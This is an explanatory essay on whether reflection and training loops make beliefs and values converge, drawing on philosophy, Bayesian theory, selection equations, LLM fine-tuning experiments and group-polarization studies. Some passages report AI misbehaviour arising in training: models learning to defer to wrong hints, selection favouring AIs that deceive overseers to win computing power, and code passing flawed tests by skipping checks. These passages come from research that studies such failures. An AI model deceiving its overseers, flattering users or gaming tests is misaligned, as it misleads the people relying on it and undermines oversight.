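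Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened the objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone whose considered judgments include the view that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. This person could follow the method correctly and make the rest of their opinions fit that view, but the view would still be unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath argued that it also matters whether people have good reason for the judgments they start from.

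Rawls's rules for choosing judgments might even make things worse, because they allow people to discard judgments they hold with little confidence. The encyclopedia entry describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but isn't sure about either. If this person discards their hesitant judgments before they begin reflecting, they lose the ones most likely to correct the rest.

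Defenders reply that wide reflection can be radical. Rawls treated even firm convictions as provisional, and someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche may end up with a completely different outlook. The method's rules also restrict where reflection can end. For example, judgments people make while frightened don't count, so a moral code that kept everyone frightened would leave nobody able to use the method. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that since nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, people have little choice but to appeal to human judgment in some form.

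These replies show that reflection can correct a bad starting point, but not that it will. The encyclopedia entry points out that a principle or theory affects the outcome only if the person reflecting finds it persuasive. Someone who hears every argument against random killing and finds none persuasive will not change their view.

### What people would want after ideal reflection

Because actual people reflect imperfectly, some philosophers have asked what people would want if they reflected much better. Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. For example, the fully informed version needs no map of the city but would want the actual person to have one.

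Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a similar idea to a superintelligent AI. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would act on these wishes where they agreed. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A.

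The diamond case is easy because the man's goal is clear and he is wrong only about a fact. It's harder to say what someone would want if they knew everything, because learning changes people. David Sobel argued in 1994 that some lives can't be appreciated by anyone who knows too much about the others. Someone who has tried life in a dozen cities can't find out what it's like to be an Amish farmer who has never considered leaving. They could forget each life before trying the next, but would then have trouble comparing them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information might change someone so much that it's unclear why the changed person's wishes should have authority over the original person.

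The order of reflection may matter too. Suppose a student reads a brilliant defence of selfishness and then spends a year nursing a sick parent. The book might make that year feel like a waste, whereas a student who did the nursing first might find the book shallow. Both end up with the same experiences but possibly different values, and "full information" doesn't determine which of them reflected properly.

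Somebody also has to choose the method of reflection. If people choose it by their present values, any flaws in those values can shape the process meant to remove them. If their idealised selves choose it, the definition is circular. Requiring people to approve of the method afterwards doesn't help much, because someone who has been turned into a fanatic will usually be grateful for the process that did it, much as Lewis's fortune teller consults the crystal ball and concludes that it is reliable.

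The most promising reply is to settle for partial agreement. A person's possible idealised selves might disagree about how to weigh beauty against comfort but all reject torture for fun. The actual person would then have good reason to reject it too. Yudkowsky's proposal takes this approach by having the AI act only where people's wishes agree. How useful this would be depends on how much agreement there is.

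### Would different starting points converge?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that people are unlikely to reach full agreement about what is good. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but those things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more precisely. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become an undifferentiated state of bliss, which would look like a disaster to someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying meaningful preferences.

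The essay also compares moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same place will still be close together after 10 metres, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction could leave them far apart. People may therefore agree now only because nobody has reflected for very long. Some of their agreement also comes from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president reported a divine revelation after years of pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

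Advanced AI could settle factual disputes and point out errors that people would recognise, but Forethought expects many disagreements to remain. Two people who want to maximise happiness could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People might also choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers, and ask them only how to achieve their goals, not whether those goals are wrong.

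Convergence is more likely if there are moral facts to discover, though people who discovered them might not want to act on them. If there are no such facts, MacAskill and his co-author see little reason to expect different people's preferred ways of reflecting to lead to the same place. But their standard is demanding, because they think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. Rough agreement might be enough to prevent atrocities even if it is useless for designing a perfect world. They also have some hope for compromise, in which groups with different values trade so that each gets most of what it wants.

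### What a Bayesian can expect from reflection

Beliefs about facts are easier to analyse, because probability theory has rules for how confidence should change. A Bayesian is an idealised reasoner who gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Suppose a doctor is 60 percent confident that a drug works. A trial has an 80 percent chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't.

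The doctor should expect a positive result with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A positive result would raise the doctor's confidence to 0.48/0.6, or 80 percent, and a negative one would lower it to 0.12/0.4, or 30 percent. The average of these, weighted by how likely each result is, comes to

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6,

which is the confidence the doctor started with.

For any hypothesis and any evidence, a Bayesian's expected future confidence equals their present confidence. They can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction. Thinking without new evidence changes nothing for an ideal reasoner, who already sees every consequence of their beliefs. For ordinary people, an hour's thought is more like a small experiment, since it may turn up something they had overlooked. But someone who is sure that an hour's thought will make them more confident in their business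 plan should either be more confident now or suspect that their thinking will be biased.

This result concerns what the doctor expects, and a better-informed observer might expect something else. An observer who knows that the drug works expects the trial to raise the doctor's confidence to an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70 percent. One who knows that the drug doesn't work expects the doctor's confidence to fall to an average of 45 percent. Either way, the doctor should on average move towards the truth, provided they are right about how reliable the trial is. This correction comes from the trial, so a doctor who only reflected would not get it.

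Evidence can also bring people's beliefs closer together. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians who see the same growing stream of evidence will almost certainly come to make nearly the same predictions, if they initially agree on which events have zero probability. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds that it is biased by 0.7/0.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5. The table shows how confident three people become that the coin is biased if 70 percent of the tosses are heads.

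| Tosses | Starts at 0.9 | Starts at 0.1 | Starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |

The believer and the sceptic start far apart, but after 100 tosses both are nearly certain of the same thing. The person who started with a probability of zero never updates, because Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Even after a million heads in a row, they would conclude that a fair coin had produced a very unlikely run.

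An example from online discussions of AI suggests that an AI may not pass its errors on to a successor it designs. In the example, an AI is so certain that 51 is prime that no evidence can change its mind. It may see no need to build this belief into its successor, because it expects any competent mathematician to work it out. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 × 17. The error survives only if the AI copies its beliefs wholesale, as Arbital's entry predicts an AI with a strange prior would do.

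People can also take a long time to agree, or never agree, if they stop collecting evidence. Everitt and colleagues point out that trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers an agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, and could then keep a mistaken picture of the world indefinitely. Disagreement about sources also matters, since a newspaper's praise for a politician may raise one reader's opinion of the politician and lower that of another who thinks the paper is corrupt.

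Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about predictions, so it gives little reason to expect people's values to converge. Two people can agree on how many chickens a new farm will kill and how cheap the meat will be, and still disagree about whether to build it. Values can also change in a foreseeable direction without violating the rule about expected confidence. For example, someone may know that a year in a monastery would make them care less about money.

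### Predictions for real groups and AI systems

If reflection corrects beliefs, discussion should change people's minds mainly when it gives them facts or arguments they didn't have. Learning that others independently reached the same conclusion is a reason for more confidence, but people who already knew that others agreed should have taken it into account. If like-minded people reliably become more extreme after talking, and could have predicted it, they are not reasoning as ideal Bayesians. Sects and political movements should also correct themselves more when members keep meeting people who disagree with them, because arguing can't expose a mistake that everyone shares.

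A language model should likewise correct its answers better when it can run a program or look something up than when it only rereads them. Retraining is a poor test of preservation. Omohundro's argument is about agents that choose their own changes, and a model usually has little control over how training adjusts its weights, so its values could drift a long way without contradicting his argument. AI agents that rewrite their own instructions do choose their changes, and if they can foresee the effects, they should improve their methods without changing their goals. If the goals of such agents steadily drifted despite good foresight, that would be strong evidence against preservation.

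## The view that the outcome depends on the judge and the options

The third view is that the direction of a loop depends on the judge and the candidate answers. If a model sometimes writes cautious answers and sometimes reckless ones, it will move toward whichever kind the judge prefers. The judge's preference matters less when the candidates are alike, because choosing any of them will change the model little.

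Evolutionary biologists and breeders worked out the arithmetic long before anyone retrained a language model.

### How selection moves an average

Suppose a model writes six answers to a question about a gamble, and their recklessness scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The average is 0.5. A judge keeps two of them, with scores of 0.5 and 0.8, which raises the average by 0.15 to 0.65.

For a general formula, let *z* be a candidate's score, and let *k* be 1 if the judge keeps the candidate and 0 if not.

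1. The average score of all the candidates is mean(*z*).
2. The average score of the kept candidates is the total of *kz* divided by the total of *k*. Dividing both totals by the number of candidates turns this into mean(*kz*)/mean(*k*).
3. The change is the second average minus the first, which is (mean(*kz*) − mean(*k*) × mean(*z*))/mean(*k*).
4. The top of that fraction is the covariance of *k* and *z*, which is positive when the judge tends to keep high scorers and negative when it tends to keep low scorers.

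So the result is

change in the average = covariance of being kept with the trait ÷ average retention.

In the example, the covariance is 0.217 − 0.167, or 0.05. The judge keeps a third of the candidates, and 0.05 divided by a third is 0.15, as before.

This is the selection part of an equation that George Price published in 1970. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the full equation has a second part, transmission, which accounts for differences between parents and offspring. In a training loop, that would be any gap between the answers the judge kept and the answers the retrained model writes. The selection part also covers a political party whose moderates leave, since the party's average view shifts even if nobody changes their mind.

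The Price equation follows from definitions, so it is true of every loop, whether mistakes grow or shrink. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner replies that the equation is useful as a definition of selection, not as a prediction. The equation therefore can't show that the third view is right and the other two are wrong. Showing that would require measuring the judge and the candidates early on and using those measurements to forecast correctly where the loop will go.

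### The breeder's equation

Breeders need forecasts because they have to decide which plants to cross before they know how the offspring will turn out. In *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019) describe the standard tool, the breeder's equation, which they credit to Lush. The equation predicts the gain from one breeding cycle by multiplying selection intensity, selection accuracy and the spread of the trait.

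Suppose a rice breeder keeps the best-performing third of the plants in a field trial. If trial results follow a bell curve, those plants average 1.09 standard deviations above the mean. But some of them did well only because they grew in better soil. If trial results have a correlation of 0.5 with heritable yield, the chosen plants average only about half as many standard deviations above the mean in heritable yield. If the standard deviation of heritable yield is 0.4 tonnes per hectare, the breeder can expect a gain of 1.09 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.2 tonnes per hectare.

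In a training loop, the judge's preference replaces the field trial, and agreement replaces accuracy:

change ≈ selection strength × spread × agreement.

The selection strength depends on how picky the judge is. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the formula for a large pool: the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, divided by the share kept. This is where the 1.09 comes from. In a pool of only six, keeping the best two gives about 0.95, while keeping only the best one gives 1.27 and keeping the best three gives 0.70. For two out of six, the strength is close enough to 1 to leave out:

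change ≈ spread × agreement.

If the average is 0.50, the spread is 0.2 and the agreement is +0.5, the next average should be about 0.60. If the agreement is −0.5 instead, the next average should be about 0.40. If the spread is zero, the average stays the same whichever candidates the judge keeps, because they are all the same.

Applying the rule repeatedly shows how one loop can produce all three outcomes. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers recommend a reckless gamble. When an answer either has a trait or lacks it, the spread is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of answers with the trait. Here the spread is 0.22. The table's figures hold if agreement stays the same throughout and the retrained model matches the answers the judge kept.

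| Agreement | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a weak preference for recklessness nearly doubles it in the first round. The gain in the top row falls from about 1.9 to 1.1 by the tenth round, because fewer cautious answers are left to replace.

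### Selection uses up its own material

Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures and let the user pick one, and some of the picks end up in training data for later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens if each new model trains only on such picks. If *r* is how much users like a picture, *r*\* is the highest value the first model can reach, and users choose among *K* pictures, then the average of *eʳ* rises each round by at least

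((*K* − 1)/*K*) × variance of *eʳ* ÷ *e*^(*r*\*).

With four pictures the first factor is ¾, and with one picture it is 0, since the user has no choice. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average approaches its maximum while the variance shrinks to zero. The loop ends with a model that makes only the most popular of the kinds of picture the first model could make. It amplifies any bias in the users' taste along with their good judgment.

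Breeders have the same problem, and some of them give up a little progress to avoid it. Cobb and colleagues describe a method that limits how closely related the chosen parents are, so that breeders still have variation to select from in later generations. New mutations also restore some variation. A language model that writes with some randomness may likewise produce answers its predecessor never wrote, a possibility the proof by Ferbach and colleagues doesn't account for.

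### How wrong a judge can be

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can reduce wrong answers even when the judge makes many mistakes, whereas the compounding argument assumes that a slightly flawed judge is enough to make mistakes grow. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The paper measures a judge by *J*, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A judge that accepts 70 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.2, and in the paper's model of training it still drives the share of wrong answers towards zero.

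If *p* is the share of wrong answers, their equation for how fast it changes is

d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning speed and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. Only *J* can change the direction. If it is positive, errors die out. At zero they persist, apart from random drift that comes from judging only a few answers at a time, and below zero they take over. The terms in *p* do the work of spread, because they vanish when the answers are all right or all wrong. A model that never solves a problem gets nothing from the training, however good the judge is.

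To test this, Rad and colleagues corrupted the judge's verdicts by set amounts while training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative. In the theoretical model, noise that leaves *J* above zero slows learning but doesn't change its final outcome.

This is encouraging for loops with error-prone judges, but it assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose a set of software tests has a tight time limit and never includes an empty list. Programs that skip the check for empty lists run slightly faster, so they pass slightly more often than correct ones. *J* could be high overall while this bug spreads. A judge that consistently misses the same error is therefore more dangerous than one that makes more mistakes at random.

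### The value dynamics experiment

In 2026, a researcher tested whether spread and agreement can forecast how a model's values change, in a project on "value dynamics". The researcher first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to tend either to take risks or to write insecure code. Risk-taking was measured as the share of answers that chose the risky gamble. For insecure code, the fine-tuned model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the original model rated how insecure the answers were.

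In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it rated highest, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait again on prompts that weren't in the training data. The judge and the source of answers varied between runs.

The simplest prediction was that the model's next score would equal the average score of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, this was off by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The improvement was modest, partly because the model didn't move very far in a typical round. Over 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the whole pool.

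Forecasts of whole runs did much better. The researcher measured the spread, the agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round, then applied the rule repeatedly without updating those measurements. The forecast of the final score was off by 0.118 on average, while assuming no change was off by 0.431. The forecast error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Most of the movement happened in the first few rounds.

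The researcher also simulated the loops with random noise in the measurements, the judge's choices and the training. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones, and 89 percent of the real final scores fell within ranges meant to contain 80 percent of them.

Two further runs tested whether changing spread or agreement changes the outcome. In one, the trait had stopped changing because the candidates had become too similar, and adding answers from the original model made it start changing again. In the other, the trait had risen almost to the top of the scale when the researcher replaced the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer. This set agreement to −1, and the trait came back down. These results are encouraging, but each comes from a single run, so they are weak evidence about how reliable such fixes would be.

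Some results were harder to forecast. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices), some models went up and others went down. The forecast depended on agreement staying the same, but agreement drifted differently in each run.

This five-week project used two small models, two traits and short loops, so its results can't show how a large model would behave over hundreds of rounds. It is still the most direct test of the third view, because it followed the same traits through repeated selection and made forecasts that could have been wrong. This rule usually predicted in which of two otherwise identical loops a trait would increase, and the other two views give no basis for predicting this.

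### Where agreement comes from

A judge's choices can make a trait more common even when the judge isn't selecting for it. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations floppy ears and spotted coats also appeared. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models.

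In one experiment, a very small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about which answer another person had suggested. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, not for deferring to the person. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, deferring often led to a correct answer, and the model learned to do it. By the end of training, it followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When the hints were right only 10 or 25 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, it hardly followed wrong hints at all.

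The Price equation reproduced the change in hint-following to within 0.033 in every condition. But Soubki and colleagues calculated it from models before and after each update, so it explained changes that had already happened. Researchers can sometimes predict changes in advance. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used only the training data to predict how a stage of training would change a model's values, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

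Agreement might also come from candidates that learn to please the judge. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving people gets an AI more computing power, selection favours deception along with real ability. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tests instead of human judgment. But because the AIs design the candidates, one could make all its successors worse in the same way, and even an excellent judge would have no better option to choose.

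Agreement can change even when the judge's preferences stay fixed. Suppose a judge prefers moderate risk, about 0.6 on the scale. It would choose the riskier candidates when they average 0.3, making agreement positive, and the safer ones when they average 0.8, making agreement negative. This judge would move a model towards 0.6 from either side. A judge that prefers the most typical-sounding answers would instead reinforce whichever tendency was already more common, favouring risk when most answers were risky and caution when most were cautious. Near an even split, a few chance answers could decide which way the model moved, which is one way runs with different seeds could end up far apart.

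If the model is also the judge, training changes the judge's preferences as well as the candidates. The compounding view could still be right about such a loop if each round made the judge favor the flaw more, and the correction view could be right if the judge came to prefer candidates without it. Measuring agreement only at the start can't distinguish these cases. Soubki and colleagues point out that forecasting a whole training run would also require a rule for how the model and its traits change from step to step, which the Price equation doesn't supply.

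## Does discussion among people who agree make them more extreme?

Group polarization is the tendency of a group to move, after discussion, further in the direction its members already leaned. If four people who mildly favour a new road discuss it for half an hour, they will probably favour it more strongly afterwards. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, counted more than 200 studies that had found the effect. Almost all the evidence, however, comes from single discussions, so it doesn't show whether further discussions would amplify the shift, add to it steadily or leave it unchanged.

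### From risky shifts to polarized groups

Psychologists came across the effect while studying risk. For his 1961 master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, James Stoner gave management students a set of dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure job for life gets an offer from a new company that pays more but might fail. The students chose the lowest odds of the company surviving that would justify accepting. Each student answered alone, then in a group that had to decide unanimously, then alone again.

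Twelve of the 13 groups accepted more risk than their typical member had, although the usual view at the time was that committees are cautious. The private answers changed less. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that 39 percent of them moved towards risk, 16 percent towards caution and 45 percent stayed the same.

Groups became more cautious when they discussed other dilemmas, such as whether to get married or whether to board a plane with severe stomach pains. The direction of the shift depended on where the members started. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes American groups that favoured risk before they started talking and moved further towards it, and Taiwanese groups that had not favoured risk and moved towards caution.

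In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect extends beyond risk. They asked French students to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. The average for de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18 after discussion, and the average for Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Both averages became more extreme, but were still only a little over a third of the way from neutral to the end of the scale.

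A group's average can also become more extreme when none of its members does. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the example of four people with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −2, which average 1.5. If discussion only persuades the dissenter to move from −2 to 0, the neutral point, the group's average rises to 2, but the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.

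Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the early evidence came from dissenters giving way like this. Two studies had found that group averages became more extreme while individual opinions did not. But a 1971 experiment by David Myers and George Bishop used only questions on which most people already leaned the same way, and individual opinions became more extreme too. Dissenters giving way and individuals becoming more extreme both seem to happen, and a shift in the group average could come from either.

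### Why talking moves people

One explanation is that like-minded people share a one-sided set of arguments. Suppose three residents support a bypass. Each knows two arguments for it that the others don't, and all three know the same single argument against it. After they talk, each knows six arguments for the bypass and still only one against. All three now have more reason to support it, even if they weigh the arguments fairly. In Myers and Bishop's experiment, 76 percent of the arguments supported the side that most people already favoured.

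Another explanation is that people compare themselves with one another. Someone who thinks she is unusually keen on the bypass may discover that her neighbours are just as keen. To stay keener than average, she has to take a stronger position, and if everyone does this, the group's average position becomes more extreme.

Experiments support both explanations. People shift when they hear new arguments without learning anyone else's position, and they also shift when they see other people's positions without hearing any arguments. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defended the view that arguments alone are enough, against critics who thought that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that both processes contribute, but that arguments have the larger effect.

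Evenly split groups can separate the two explanations. If people mainly want to stand out among those on their own side, the opposing halves of a group should move further apart. If they mainly respond to arguments, the halves should move closer together, because each hears arguments it hadn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved strongly towards each other, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison.

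A third possibility is that agreement makes people more confident. Someone who isn't sure about the bypass may pick a moderate answer to be safe. When the neighbours agree, that person has less doubt, and a stronger answer seems reasonable. Moscovici and Zavalloni suggested that discussion increases certainty, and later work confirmed that people with more extreme positions tend to be more confident, though that correlation doesn't show which causes which.

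Brauer and colleagues suspected that people also persuade themselves by talking. In an ordinary discussion, people who say more about an issue usually also hear more about it, so the researchers controlled which issues each person spoke about. They put 140 students into 35 groups of four whose members broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an issue chosen by a fixed schedule. Over 15 meetings, a student might state an opinion on one issue six times and never mention another.

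Brauer and colleagues found that repeating an opinion made it more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members borrowed each other's arguments. In a second experiment, they told members of some groups to use each other's arguments and members of other groups not to. Repetition again had more effect in the groups that borrowed arguments.

These mechanisms would have different effects on a group that keeps meeting. If polarization came only from new arguments, it should slow down and stop as the group runs out of them. Repetition could keep polarizing the group without new material. Members could repeat the same six points about the bypass for years, though each repetition might have less effect than the one before.

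### Ten groups in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) is the clearest demonstration that discussion among people who agree makes their political opinions more extreme. Its 63 participants came from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and each joined one of ten groups made up of people from their own city. The groups discussed three questions for 15 minutes each: whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether it should have affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to form civil unions.

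In 26 of the 30 discussions, the group's views moved further in the direction its members already leaned. The gap between views in Boulder and Colorado Springs rose from 4.59 to 6.24 on a ten-point scale. Disagreement within groups also shrank, with the median standard deviation falling from 1.17 to 0.69.

This is a large change for 45 minutes of talk, but the researchers set up conditions that favoured it. They screened participants to make sure the groups were like-minded, and asked each group to try to reach a consensus. That instruction could account for much of the fall in disagreement. It could also have moved the averages, if dissenters gave way as in the example from Lamm and colleagues. Each group met only once, so the experiment can't show whether a second discussion would have moved people as far again.

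### What happens in mixed groups

Organisers of a Deliberative Poll recruit a random sample of the public, assign people to small groups at random, and give everyone briefing materials with arguments on each side. Moderators lead the discussions, and panels of experts who disagree with each other answer the groups' questions. Participants don't have to reach a consensus or vote in front of the others, and they record their final opinions privately.

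Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 of these events in *Deliberative Distortions?*, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Groups discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45.4 percent of these pairs. The average shift was 0.022 towards the middle on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as if five people in a group of twenty each moved by a tenth of the scale.

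Participants did change position, by about 0.2 on average, but the changes went in both directions. The spread of positions within groups fell in 59.5 percent of cases, though the average reduction was tiny. Luskin and colleagues conclude that well-designed deliberation doesn't have to polarize people. They still expect everyday discussions, in which people do less to weigh the arguments on each side, to polarize more often than they moderate. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, invented the Deliberative Poll, so he had some stake in the answer. But Sunstein had already noted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups didn't systematically polarize, and attributed this to the unusual setting.

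Fishkin also led America in One Room, an event in Dallas in September 2019. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report that 526 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Another 844 people answered the same questions without attending. The researchers classed 26 of the 47 policy proposals as extremely polarized before the event, with many Democrats and Republicans at opposite ends of the scale.

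The table gives the average support for four of these proposals, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The DACA programme protects people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children.

| Proposal | Republicans before → after | Democrats before → after | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Continue DACA | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
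| More visas for low-skilled workers | 4.52 → 6.38 | 7.28 → 8.17 | 2.76 → 1.79 |
| A Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On immigration, the gap between the parties closed because Republicans moved a long way. Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned, even though they were talking to people who disagreed with them. A study that had followed only the Democrats might have reported group polarization. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

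People who start at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so some will look more moderate the second time they are asked, whatever happens in between. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it an average of 6.49 afterwards. The people who stayed at home are a check on this effect, and Fishkin and colleagues found that their opinions changed very little.

The Colorado and Dallas groups differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature mattered. The Colorado groups were like-minded and aimed for consensus, while the Dallas groups were mixed and had moderators, balanced materials, experts and private ballots. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, separated some of these features by having like-minded people discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups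 that talked freely polarized, but groups with a facilitator and rules for discussion did not. If that holds generally, a group may not need opponents present to avoid polarizing, as long as something makes its members consider the other side.

### Do groups become less accurate?

None of these results shows that anyone became more mistaken. There is no agreed right answer about affirmative action, so researchers who want to measure accuracy ask about quantities they can look up.

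In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. Each student estimated the same quantity five times, and some of them saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates grew closer together and their confidence rose, but their collective estimate didn't become reliably more accurate, so their agreement wasn't a sign that they were right.

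Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). More than a thousand people made estimates online, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average moved closer to the truth. When one person was connected to everybody else, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

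The estimates improved because people whose first guesses were good tended to revise less. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 60 and 50, for an average of 70.

- If all three move halfway to the average, they end up at 85, 65 and 60, and the average is still 70.
- If the person who guessed 100 stays put and the other two move, the average rises to 75.
- If the person who guessed 50 stays put and the other two move, the average falls to about 67.

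Whether discussion helps therefore depends on whether people who are right are harder to persuade than people who are wrong. This seems to be true for general knowledge, but the opposite could easily be true for a subject on which the most confident people are cranks.

In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola tested whether exchanging estimates improves accuracy even on political facts, where members of one party might share a bias. They put people into networks with members of their own party and asked them politically slanted factual questions. Exchanging estimates made each party's average more accurate and brought the two averages closer together, even though neither party heard from the other.

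This seems to contradict the Colorado result, but the tasks were very different. Becker and colleagues' participants saw numbers and answered questions that had correct answers. The people in Colorado argued about what the country should do, face to face with neighbours whose approval they may have wanted. Like-minded people can probably improve one another's factual estimates and still make one another's political demands more extreme.

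### When is it rational to become more extreme?

People who agree can be right to become more confident, and so more extreme, after a discussion. Suppose three jurors are deciding whether a company knew that its product was dangerous. Each begins at even odds and has noticed a different clue that is twice as likely if the company knew as if it didn't, so each is 67 percent confident that it knew. When they pool the three clues, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and all three should be 89 percent confident.

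Now suppose they all got their clue from the same newspaper article. Together they have only one clue, so they should stay at 67 percent. But if they treat one another's opinions as independent evidence, they will end up at 89 percent. If they meet again and make the same mistake, each will multiply three sets of 8-to-1 odds and get 512 to 1.

| Confidence that the company knew (%) | Before | After 1 meeting | After 2 |
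|---|---|---|---|
| Three different clues, each counted once | 67 | 89 | 89 |
| One shared article, counted once | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| One shared article, counted as new each time | 67 | 89 | 99.8 |

In the last row, the logarithm of the odds triples at every meeting, a gain of 3. The careful group and the careless group both reach 89 percent after one meeting, but only the careless group will keep updating.

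In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) use the term "Credulous Bayesians" for people who give too much weight to what others tell them when those others share a source, belong to an unrepresentative group, or are speaking to win approval or to manipulate. Glaeser and Sunstein accept that polarization can come from rational updating but find that explanation implausible in many settings.

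Psychologists can predict polarization because they chose the groups and know that the members agree. A participant who also knows that the members agree should have taken it into account before arriving. The same goes for anyone in the experiment by Brauer and colleagues who became more extreme by saying the same thing six times.

### Groups of language models

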